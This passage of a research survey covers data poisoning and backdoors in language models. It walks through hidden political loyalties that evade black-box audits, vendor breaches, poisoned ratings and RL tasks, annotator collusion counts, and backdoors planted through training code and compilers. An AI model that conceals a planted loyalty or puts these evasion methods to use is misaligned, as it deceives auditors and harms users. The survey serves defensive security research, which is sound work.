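The researchers tested the models on new conversations written by a different model, and counted the loyalty as activated if a conversation contained at least one loyal reply. From the smallest model to the largest, the loyalty activated in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the 200 conversations that should have triggered it. It activated in at most 2.5% of conversations without extreme intentions and at most 1% of those about the wrong politician.

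These activation rates are probably a little too high, because the language model that did the scoring sometimes wrongly marked conversations as loyal. The researchers checked 14 suitable conversations that it had marked as loyal and agreed with 12. If that ratio held throughout, the true activation rate would be about 60%, although 14 conversations is a small sample.

The refusals in the training data made the loyalty much more precise. A model with 7 billion weights trained only on the encouraging examples activated slightly more often when it was supposed to, at 77%. But it also activated in 19% of conversations about other politicians, especially ones who resembled the principal, and in 39% of conversations in which the user had extreme intentions against the principal. An attacker who left out the refusals would risk exposing the loyalty.

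### What black-box audits found

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty in five ways. They asked the model about it directly, wrote the opening of its answer, wrote the opening of its private notes, prompted it without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They made 30 attempts with each method on each model, and repeated this for auditors with different amounts of knowledge. The table shows the share of the 150 attempts that revealed the loyalty.

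| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have hidden loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activating condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

When the auditor knew only the principal, the most successful method was to question the 7-billion-weight model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts (17%). An auditor can ask more than once, so the attacker's overall risk of exposure could be higher. If each question had an independent 17% chance of working, ten questions would expose the loyalty about 84% of the time.

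The auditor would still have to recognise a true confession. Models under this sort of pressure often invent secret loyalties, and the researchers rejected 35 of the 106 confessions that their automated judge had accepted. They could do this because they knew which loyalty they had planted, which a real auditor would not know.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic that makes up scenarios and holds whole conversations with a model. Unless they gave Petri both the principal and the condition, its scores for the loyal models were hard to distinguish from those for the original models. When they gave it both, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of each model's 20 conversations. But the unmodified 1.5-billion-weight model gave similar answers in 70% of its conversations, because weak models often help with harmful requests.

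In three further models, trained on more diluted poison, the loyalty activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the standard tests but in only 3 of 60 realistic conversations with Petri, even when Petri had full information. A loyalty that rarely activates outside conversations like those in its training data is hard to find, but it is also of little use to the principal.

### Finding the poison in the training data

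Screening the data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset on a scale of 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning).

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

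The counts are so small that finding one poisoned conversation among three flagged is consistent with a true precision anywhere from about 6% to 79%. The fall in precision is still expected, because every sample had two false alarms while the number of poisoned conversations shrank. A random sample of 100 would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the screen caught roughly 40% of them.

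Lamerton and Roger argue that one such example should be enough to start an investigation, because there is no innocent reason for post-training data to include an assistant giving practical advice on political violence. In web data, however, extremist writing is common and the poison would be far rarer. If 39,000 poisoned documents were hidden among 10 billion, a screen that caught 40% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would flag about 13,000 clean documents for every poisoned one.

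### Why the loyalty took more training than a trigger

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger used the same training method to give the 7-billion-weight model a fixed backdoor, which made it declare its love for the politician in response to a set phrase. The model began to learn this after about 640 examples, and by 896 it made the declaration in all 200 tests. They trained the loyalty on the full set of about 60,000 conversations, roughly 67 times as many, and it still activated only 70% of the time.

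The gap is smaller if the backdoor has to be precise. After about 1,000 examples, the model also declared its love in 21% of tests without the trigger, and this rate took until 16,000 examples to fall to 1%. The loyalty was also harder to instill because it had to override the model's training to refuse requests for help with violence. Training a model merely to recommend the principal's products might take fewer examples. Lamerton and Roger did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work. When they diluted the poison, they deliberately kept the model's exposure to it at about 48,000 conversations, counting repeats.

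At that exposure, adding clean data made little difference. The loyalty activated in 61.5% of tests when 12.5% of the data was poisoned and in 55.5% when 3.125% was, a difference that could be due to chance. So here too, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. But a few tens of thousands of poisoned documents would make up a share of a frontier model's pretraining data thousands of times smaller than any tested.

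### What this means for planted web text

An outsider would probably find a loyalty much harder to plant than a trigger. About 39,000 of the training conversations showed the loyal behaviour. If an outsider needed that many documents, and 4% of planted comments survived crawling and curation as in Graf and colleagues' simulation, they would have to post about a million comments. Planting the fixed trigger's 896 examples would take about 22,000 comments. Both figures assume that one comment could replace one conversation, which favours the outsider because comments are much shorter.

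Lamerton and Roger also had two advantages that an attacker who can only plant text would lack. First, they controlled the training process, so they could add a penalty whenever the model's answers to ordinary requests drifted from the original model's. This helped keep its normal behaviour almost unchanged. Second, they planted the loyalty last, so no later training could remove it. Poison in pretraining data would have to survive the developer's safety training, which directly opposes the kind of behaviour they planted.

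But the count of 39,000 may not apply to pretraining. The loyalty came entirely from examples of an assistant behaving loyally, and Hu and colleagues found that a planted command survived post-training far better when documents stated the rule in prose. No published experiment has tried to teach a loyalty through such documents in pretraining and then measured it after post-training.

A commenter on Kwon's essay thinks a loyalty would be easy to plant. A capable model already knows who a major government or company is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so training would only need to connect this knowledge to a cue. The commenter cites Betley and colleagues, who gave a model Hitler's persona by training it on a set of harmless facts. Kwon agrees that the model has the knowledge, but replies that a lasting disposition to act on it is harder to instil than a persona. Lamerton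 and Roger's results fit Kwon's view better. Their models already knew who the politician was, but even after training on tens of thousands of examples, their loyalty was unreliable in unfamiliar conversations. A larger model might generalise better, but the loyalty activated no more often in their 32-billion-weight model than in their smallest one.

### Later models and white-box tests

*Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to broaden the range of actions taken by Lamerton and Roger's smallest model through further training. Another AI model judged its answers against written principles that rewarded variety, selectivity and concealment. The original model had relied almost entirely on encouragement and information, but the new version spread its help across five types of action, including attacks on an opponent's reputation. It also stayed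 dormant more often when the user supported a different politician, in 92% of cases, up from 74%.

Black-box questions still revealed nothing until the auditor knew the principal. They then worked in 19% of attempts, compared with 10% for the original. The experiment covered one small model and relied on an AI judge for nearly every measurement. The model also learned variety because the trainers rewarded variety, and someone who can only plant documents cannot control rewards.

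Comparing how a model treats different parties may reveal a hidden loyalty better than asking about it. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* (2026) describes an audit by a participant in a weekend research event, whose organisers supplied a 7-billion-parameter model with a hidden loyalty. The model denied having one. But when given business and legal scenarios that differed only in the organisation named, it recommended strict scrutiny for one organisation and made excuses for the other.

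The most striking result comes from white-box tests under favourable conditions. In *LoyalLens* (2026), 2vane trained pairs of small models on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens of answers, which favoured a fictional principal in one model and were neutral in the other. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity told them apart perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. But the classifier needed the matched clean model for comparison, and a developer that suspected its pretraining data had been poisoned would have to repeat the run without the poison to get such a model. A classifier built for one principal also failed on another.

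2vane also found that the model did not favour its principal more strongly when the principal had more at stake, which suggests that the training had produced a liking for the principal rather than a goal of helping them. White-box results may also depend on how researchers make their test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the training method strongly affects how easy a planted behaviour is to interpret.

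### Whether a serious loyalty is possible yet

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues consider hidden loyalties a serious and neglected threat. They cite the models that evaded black-box audits, and a released model that looked up one person's views before answering some political questions. However, much of the concern is about insiders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) says that foreign adversaries might plant a loyalty, but that leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk.

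Banerjee sets three conditions for a catastrophic loyalty: an attacker must be able to train it into a model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough capability and access to do great harm. Banerjee thinks the first condition already holds or nearly does, and is least certain about the second. The third would hold once models could automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives a similar threshold. On this view, most models so far couldn't have done much for a principal, even if someone could have made them loyal. A model that can't automate research could still tilt purchasing advice towards one company, though.

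The first condition is much harder for an outsider to meet. Banerjee draws on evidence from researchers who controlled the fine-tuning data, and expects that even an insider would need help from an automated AI researcher. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026) adds that an attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, because they must give the model exactly the intended goal and be confident that it worked. An insider could test the model and try again, but an outsider who plants web pages can practise only on other models and has to wait for the release to see the result.

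Banerjee also argues that defenders have several advantages, but some are weaker against outsiders. Developers could still reproduce the attack to learn what signs it leaves. They could also test for loyalty to likely principals. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, but the list would grow if it had to include every company that might want free advertising. Monitoring what employees ask AI systems to do would not catch someone who never used those systems, and an anonymous web page may be impossible to trace to its author. Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check one another, assuming that one attacker is unlikely to compromise them all. But poisoned data in Common Crawl could reach several companies at once, so the checking models might share the loyalty.

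## Breaches and experiments involving data vendors, licensors and annotators

Someone who tampered with the data that developers buy for post-training would avoid much of the curation and later training that poisoned web text has to survive. Intruders have broken into companies that supply or handle such data, although no public account shows that they altered any of it. In experiments, poisoning about 5% of human ratings, or as few as 200 reinforcement-learning tasks, was enough to plant a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests.

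### Who the suppliers are

Publishers and online platforms license text, such as the textbooks in Beam's mid-training data, to developers. Editors check textbooks before publication, so an attacker would probably have to break into the publisher's archive and change the copy it sends to developers. If a discussion site licenses its archive of public posts, an attacker could add text by opening an account and posting. Developers may also filter licensed text less strictly than web pages, as the Allen Institute did with Wikipedia. A planted passage might then have a higher survival rate than the 4% that Graf and colleagues' figures imply for planted comments, but nobody seems to have published a measurement.

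Other companies sell the work of experts. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors to write and judge training material. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is also looking for clients among Chinese developers. Scale AI does similar work, much of it through freelancers. Some vendors sell reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment combines a task, a simulated setting where the model attempts it, and a grader, usually a program, that checks the result.

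Contractors may handle users' conversations too. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action against OpenAI alleging that people at third-party companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations.

### Why each item counts for more

Developers use far less post-training data than web text. Reflection AI had 97 billion web documents after removing exact copies, but fewer than a million reinforcement-learning tasks. A few hundred poisoned items would be a tiny fraction of the web documents, but might be a noticeable share of a small dataset within the reinforcement-learning tasks.

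Post-training data also enters late, so less training follows that could remove a planted behaviour. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, a backdoor in a 7-billion-weight coding model had a 20% success rate both after clean supervised fine-tuning and after the reinforcement learning that followed. Of these two stages, a behaviour planted during supervised fine-tuning would have to survive only the reinforcement learning. An attacker who supplied the original model could design the backdoor to survive both stages, which raised the success rates to 74% and 76%. That matters mainly to developers who build on someone else's model.

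Banerjee and Aarne think that developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than pretraining data, because they expect attacks through the public web and may underestimate the risk from insiders. This is the authors' judgement, since the leading companies publish little about their checks.

### What breaches have shown

In late March 2026, attackers added malware to LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI services. The malware collected passwords and access keys, and Mercor was among the companies using LiteLLM. An extortion group called Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. *Meta freezes AI data work after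 breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the thieves might also have learned how Mercor's customers select and label their training data.

According to findings Mercor (2026) announced in June, the intruders reached sensitive information about a very limited subset of the company's nearly five million experts. Mercor said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. teiss reports that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, helped with the investigation.

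Mercor has confirmed that intruders got in and exposed personal data, but it is unclear how much, if anything, leaked about its customers' training methods. Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen data but did not claim to have changed any. Stolen keys can also allow changes, depending on their permissions, but an extortion group has little reason to make subtle ones.

Meta stopped working with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic made no public comment. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web mentions any developer checking whether the data it had already received had been altered. By July, according to Dina, Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach.

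The 2025 exposure at Scale AI came closer to giving outsiders a chance to tamper. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises a Business Insider investigation of 85 project documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. They included at least seven confidential manuals on improving Google's chatbot and 700 prompts for an xAI project. If the editable documents included instructions for annotators, an outsider could have changed how hundreds of people rated answers without bribing any of them. There is no report of a malicious edit.

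Scale AI turned off public sharing and said it was investigating. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond. Google and Microsoft were reportedly backing away from Scale AI at about that time, but that may have been because Meta had just bought a large stake in the company rather than because of the leak.

Getting hired by a vendor may be easier than breaking into one. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes internal documents about a Scale AI project for Google that was supposed to employ experts. Between March 2023 and April 2024, freelancers flooded it with gibberish, false information and text written by chatbots. Former workers said that nobody checked qualifications and that some people Scale AI had removed came back by disguising their location. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had removed the spam before anything reached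 a customer. The spammers wanted money, and their obviously bad work is easier to catch than the work of a saboteur who does good work nearly all the time. Still, the episode weakens Banerjee and Aarne's argument that poisoning post-training data generally requires inside access.

In a newer case, an intruder went beyond reading a supplier's data and changed software that programmers might install. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, explains that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records of its coding agents' work. Some records contained credentials, which led to a tampered version of an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code appearing in Cursor's marketplace. There is no sign that the tampering reached any training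 data. In November, Fireworks told customers about another breach, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

Rival developers often share suppliers, so one compromised supplier could give an attacker a chance to tamper with several frontier models. Mercor has worked for four of the largest developers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that security incidents at three of them involved the same testing company.

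### Poisoned human ratings

In a common form of preference training, developers use human ratings to train a reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to give answers that score highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies how a dishonest annotator could corrupt this process. The annotator writes harmful requests that contain a trigger and, when asked which of two answers is less harmful, picks the more harmful one. The goal is a model that obeys any harmful request containing the trigger but refuses harmful requests without it.

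The researchers altered an Anthropic dataset of harmlessness ratings and trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights on it. The table shows how often the smaller model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of ratings poisoned | Correct without the trigger | Correct with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
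| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer more often than not, and ordinary tests would not have detected the problem. The backdoor was much harder to pass on to the main model. Rando and Tramèr judged the main models on one response to each of 224 triggered requests. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the ratings were poisoned. For a backdoor limited to one subject, such as murder, 3% was enough.

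The share of poisoned ratings seemed to matter more than their number. Two rounds of reinforcement learning with 3% poison exposed the model to more poisoned requests than one round with 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr suggest that honest annotators disagree so often that the process already has to tolerate many wrong ratings. They made assumptions that helped the attacker, including that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer used the same requests to train the reward model and the main model.

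Other forms of preference training may need less poisoned data. According to *SAFER* (2025), later researchers planted backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of the data used in direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the ratings without a separate reward model. Others manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of ratings, which they selected by calculation. Selecting them this way probably requires access to much of the dataset, which an intruder at a vendor might have but a single annotator would not.

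An attacker might be able to tamper with training data without working as an annotator, because any user could coax a chatbot into giving undesirable answers and approve them with the feedback buttons that Banerjee and Aarne mention. But if a developer trained on a million user ratings, 50,000 would have to be dishonest to make up 5% of the total, and filters against fake accounts might detect a campaign that large.

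### Poisoned reinforcement-learning tasks

Much current reinforcement learning uses a program, rather than human ratings, to check whether each answer is correct. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted by poisoning only the problems, not the checking program. Each poisoned problem paired an ordinary question with a harmful request, and the model lost the reward if it refused. This pushed the model to comply whenever it saw the trigger.

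Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned problems to datasets of roughly 8,000 maths, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming problems. Across five models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, the average attack success rate rose from 9–25% before training to 60–76% afterwards. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as ones trained on clean problems, and their scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. The researchers chose the poisoned problems by testing them on Llama models, but the problems also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, so an attacker would not necessarily need access to the target model.

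Adding clean problems did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model reached an average success rate of 66.5% after training on the 200 poisoned problems alone, and 67.1% when the maths problems were included. This suggests that the number of poisoned tasks matters more than their share, the opposite of what Rando and Tramèr found for ratings. But the researchers did not test a dataset anywhere near the size of Beam's. Their batches of 256 problems contained about five poisoned ones on average, whereas 200 poisoned tasks in a collection of a million would average only one in every 20 batches of that size.

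The poison was also conspicuous, since anyone reading a set of maths problems would find harmful requests in it very strange. Such requests are normal in safety ratings, as Rando and Tramèr note, so a developer can't reject a rating just because it contains one. A vendor that sells complete environments could be more subtle because it also writes the grader, which it could, for example, design to reward programs that contain a particular security weakness.

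### How many annotators would have to collude

Rando and Tramèr worked with about 42,500 comparisons, so their 5% threshold comes to 2,125. Suppose that 425 annotators each write the requests for 100 comparisons and rate the answers themselves. The number of colluders needed is

poisoned comparisons ÷ (100 × share of each colluder's work that is poisoned),

rounded up.

| Goal and published threshold | Poisoned comparisons | Colluders who poison everything | Colluders who poison a tenth of their work |
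|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful request, 5% | 2,125 | 22 | 213 |
| One harmful subject, 3% | 1,275 | 13 | 128 |
| Direct preference optimisation, 0.5% | 213 | 3 | 22 |

A hostile state could get 22 colluders into a workforce of 425, especially if one person can run several accounts. Even a simple check could expose them if they poisoned everything they rated, but if they poisoned only a tenth of their work, half the workforce would have to take part. A larger dataset with the same threshold would need proportionally more colluders, unless each of them also rated more comparisons.

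Many vendors slip in gold questions, to which they already know the right answer, to catch people who answer carelessly or always choose wrongly. This check is much less useful against someone who cheats only when the trigger appears, since that person will answer ordinary gold questions correctly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also points out that many preference questions have no correct answer to check against.

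Having different people write the requests and rate the answers is a stronger defence. If the vendor assigns both jobs at random and a share q of annotators collude, only q² of the comparisons have both a dishonest writer and a dishonest rater. For that share to reach 5%, about 22% of the annotators, or 96 of the 425, would have to collude. Even then, honest people would rate 78% of the requests containing the trigger, and those ratings would train the reward model to ignore it. If three people rated each request and the majority decided, dishonest raters would decide the outcome for only about 13% of the requests containing the trigger. These figures assume that honest raters make no mistakes.

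A frontier developer could afford to have several annotators rate each comparison. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025), nine annotators judged each pair of answers for $0.96 a task, and the researchers kept only pairs that passed with confidence above 0.8. If each annotator received $0.96 per pair, the same check on 42,500 comparisons would cost about $367,000, compared with $41,000 for a single rating per comparison. Specialists such as doctors and lawyers would charge far more.

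A compromised vendor could evade most of these checks. It could send the triggered requests to accomplices, change the annotators' instructions, or alter 2,125 ratings in its database after the checks. Altering the ratings is much harder if annotators work on the developer's own platform, as they do for many of Mercor's customers.

Developers can also re-rate a sample of the comparisons they receive. If 5% of the 42,500 comparisons were poisoned, a random 1% sample would contain about 21 poisoned ones. If the reviewers also disagreed with a quarter of the honest ratings, they would find about 120 disagreements, roughly one in six of them due to poison. A reviewer might well notice that the same odd phrase kept appearing where the rater had preferred the harmful answer. If only 0.5% were poisoned, the sample would contain about two poisoned comparisons among more than 100 disagreements, and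 reviewers could easily miss the pattern.

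## Proofs of concept and recorded compromises in training software

An attacker who can't corrupt training data before a developer receives it might tamper with the software that processes it. Training programs rely on many pieces of software that other people write and update. In experiments, researchers have planted backdoors in small models by changing only the training code. Real attackers have repeatedly compromised software that AI developers use, but the best-known attacks sought credentials, computing power or remote access. Nobody has reported one that altered a model in training.

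### What malicious code could do

Malicious code in a dependency usually has the same access as the program that runs it. An attacker could use this access most simply by altering documents as the training program loads them. The poisoned documents would then enter after filtering and screening, so the chance of their inclusion would be close to 100%. The attacker could also choose when the model trains on them.

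The amount of text matters more here than on the web. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents total about 1.7 megabytes, which could fit inside a large software package. The 500,000 short documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment would take up about 400 megabytes, which somebody would probably notice.

Malicious code could also change the loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce), the order in which the model trains on its examples, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a backdoored one by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this required no retraining. Microsoft has not yet seen the technique in real use, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks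 to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026), and it found that frontier agents could identify the edited weights. An edit made halfway through a training run would also have to survive the rest of the run.

Finally, the code could copy passwords and access keys so that the attacker could break in later. The attacker would then have far more control than any planted document could give.

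### Backdoors planted through training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered the code that computes the loss. During training, their code made copies of ordinary examples, added a trigger and the attacker's chosen answer, and trained the model on both tasks at once:

total loss = a × ordinary loss + b × backdoor loss.

The code adjusted a and b automatically because the researchers assumed that the attacker could not see the data, the training run or the finished model. Someone who slipped code into a public library would be in much the same position.

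The researchers tested this on an image-recognition model trained on about 1.3 million photographs. The tampered model gave the attacker's label to 99% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 65.3%. They also fine-tuned a text model with 82 million weights to judge whether film reviews were positive. The tampered version rated 98% of reviews that mentioned a particular name as positive, compared with 53% for a clean one, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary software tests would probably have missed the change, because the tests in the three popular code libraries the researchers examined checked the format of the loss but not its value.

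In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid malicious code in the program files that come with a downloaded model. While the victim fine-tuned the model, the code searched the training data for secrets such as access keys and trained the model to repeat them in response to particular queries. Those queries appeared nowhere in the victim's data, so screening that data could not have revealed the backdoor. In the standard set-up, the attacker recovered over 98% of the secrets from models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights.

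Code review did not detect the attack either. Four automated scanners raised no alerts, and in 30 reviews, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classified the malicious parts as unusual but harmless engineering. Li and colleagues think a person who traced how data moved through the program might find the attack.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, planted backdoors without adding or changing any training examples. If L₁, L₂, …, L_N are the losses on N batches and η is the learning rate, one pass through the batches changes the weights by approximately

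−η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ ∇Lₖ.

Here ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and ∇²L is the rate at which the gradient changes with each weight. Only the second term depends on the order of the batches, and it is usually much smaller than the first because it contains the square of the learning rate.

Reordering was enough to damage a model, but to plant backdoors the researchers also repeated some genuine examples and left out others. They looked for batches of genuine images that would move the weights in nearly the same direction as batches of poisoned images. On a small image classifier, the best trigger worked 91% of the time with batches of 32 images and 69% with batches of 128. Those results required access to the model. When the attacker had only a substitute model, the same trigger worked 49% to 68% of the time. A different trigger never exceeded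 34%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

This method looks impractical for a frontier run. The researchers sampled 300 candidate batches to choose the examples for a malicious one. Testing that many on the full model would stall thousands of chips for the length of hundreds of training steps. Searching with a small substitute model would take less compute but be less accurate. An attacker who controlled data loading could simply insert poisoned text instead, although a developer might later find it in a log of the training data.

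### Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled

A compiler translates a program or model into instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a widely used compiler so that it added a backdoor while preparing finished models for use. The backdoor worked on every input containing the trigger and did not affect any others. It left the weights unchanged, so examining them would not have revealed it. The trigger for the text version did not appear anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to set it off.

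Later attacks used a genuine compiler. Compilers often rearrange calculations to make them faster, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, prepared six models so that these differences switched on a backdoor. Before compilation, the trigger did nothing and four backdoor detectors found no problem. After compilation, the trigger worked every time. Most of this work used small image classifiers.

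*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to seven language models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, testing yes-or-no decisions such as whether a treatment was safe. Across three common ways of speeding up a model, the average attack success rate ranged from 62% to 95%. With the standard compiler's speed-ups turned off, the models answered normally in about 89% of triggered tests. A small amount of clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate to 2% or less.

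These attacks take effect after training, but they affect users in the same way as tampering with the training would. The versions that use genuine compilers require the attacker to supply the weights, so they mainly threaten companies that use downloaded models. A malicious compiler, however, could affect a model that a frontier developer had trained properly. The developer would be more likely to notice if it ran its safety tests on the compiled version that customers would use, but the tests would still have to include the trigger.

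### How far these experiments are from a frontier run

Beam has about 6,100 times as many weights as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's text model and 63 times as many as the largest models that Li and colleagues attacked. Their experiments used one or two chips. In a frontier run, software splits the model and its data across thousands of chips, so code on one chip may have access to only a small part of either. Developers also modify public software for their own use, and an attacker who has never seen the modified version can't test malicious code on it.

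Extra computation could reveal the attack. The code in Li and colleagues' experiment slowed training by 13.8%, which would have added more than three and a half days to Beam's pretraining. But an attack on a frontier run might not have to last long. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the slowdown by tampering with only a tenth of the batches. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the model learned the language-switching backdoor after only four batches of entirely poisoned data. Making malicious code work inside an unfamiliar system may therefore be harder than getting the model to learn the backdoor.

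### Compromises of real software

Many researchers use the software PyTorch to build and train models. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies. People who installed the "nightly" test version of PyTorch got the malicious package instead. Clifford and colleagues cite the case as evidence that attacks through dependencies are a real threat, and say PyTorch was downloaded over 15 million times in a month. But the attack did not affect the stable version, which most people used.

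An attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years to xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and became a trusted maintainer. The attacker then released a version with hidden code that would have let its author run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

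Ultralytics makes popular image-recognition software. In December 2024, attackers got into its automated release process and added a cryptocurrency miner to the software. The company's first replacement release was infected too.

| Software | Time until discovery | How people found it | What the code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | About 5 days | Maintainers learned of the malicious package | Copied credentials and files |
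| xz, 2024 | About 5 weeks | An engineer investigated slow logins | Gave the attacker remote access |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | About 12 hours for the first bad version | Users found that the package differed from its public source code | Mined cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 69 minutes | The malware crashed a researcher's computer | Stole credentials and installed backdoors |

Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives a timeline of the LiteLLM compromise, which affected Mercor. The attackers published one malicious version at 10:39 on 24 March 2026 and a more aggressive one 13 minutes later. Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* attributes the discovery to a bug that made the malware launch endless copies of itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM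 PyPI Compromise* puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month. At that average rate, people would have downloaded it about 150,000 times in the 69 minutes before the discovery, though many would have received older, clean versions.

The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, used each theft to carry out the next. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* traces the stolen LiteLLM credentials to Trivy, a security scanner the group had compromised five days earlier. A company could therefore have exposed its keys by running the scanner.

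The attacks continued in June, when a self-spreading program called Miasma infected 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, and then attacked Microsoft's code repositories. The Context's *Microsoft's Open Source Tools Were Poisoned to Steal AI Developers' Credentials* (2026) describes the Microsoft incident as the second in a few weeks to involve the same project, so Microsoft may not have fully removed the attackers the first time.

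Most of these cases fit the idea that attackers want credentials or computing power, but xz does not. Its hidden code gave remote access, which its author could have used for almost anything. The LiteLLM malware also left backdoors on infected computers. An attacker with that kind of access to a training cluster could have altered a model, even though the malware contained no code for doing so.

### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

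Theft and cryptocurrency mining leave traces because stolen data has to leave the computer and mining uses a lot of processing power. Code that altered a few batches of training data would not have to connect to an outside computer or slow the machine much. Even the attacks on xz and LiteLLM, which were easier to detect, were discovered partly by luck.

Companies also have little reason to look for a tampered model after an ordinary breach. Trend Micro advised LiteLLM users to delete the package and replace their credentials, but neither step would reveal a change to a model. A developer that found one might not disclose it.

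If ten attempts to tamper with models had succeeded, and each had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none had become public. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence about whether a few careful attempts have succeeded, although it makes many clumsy ones unlikely.

Another, more reassuring explanation is that most criminals would rather steal credentials, which they can sell or use the same day, than tamper with a model, wait months for its release and perhaps never learn whether the attack worked. A government might be willing to wait, and at least one attacker has been patient enough to spend two years on xz.

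### Downloaded models and datasets

Developers download models and datasets as well as programs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints used in post-training could make coding agents run an attacker's code. The risk is greatest for companies that build directly on a downloaded model, though frontier developers may also use such models to rewrite training data.

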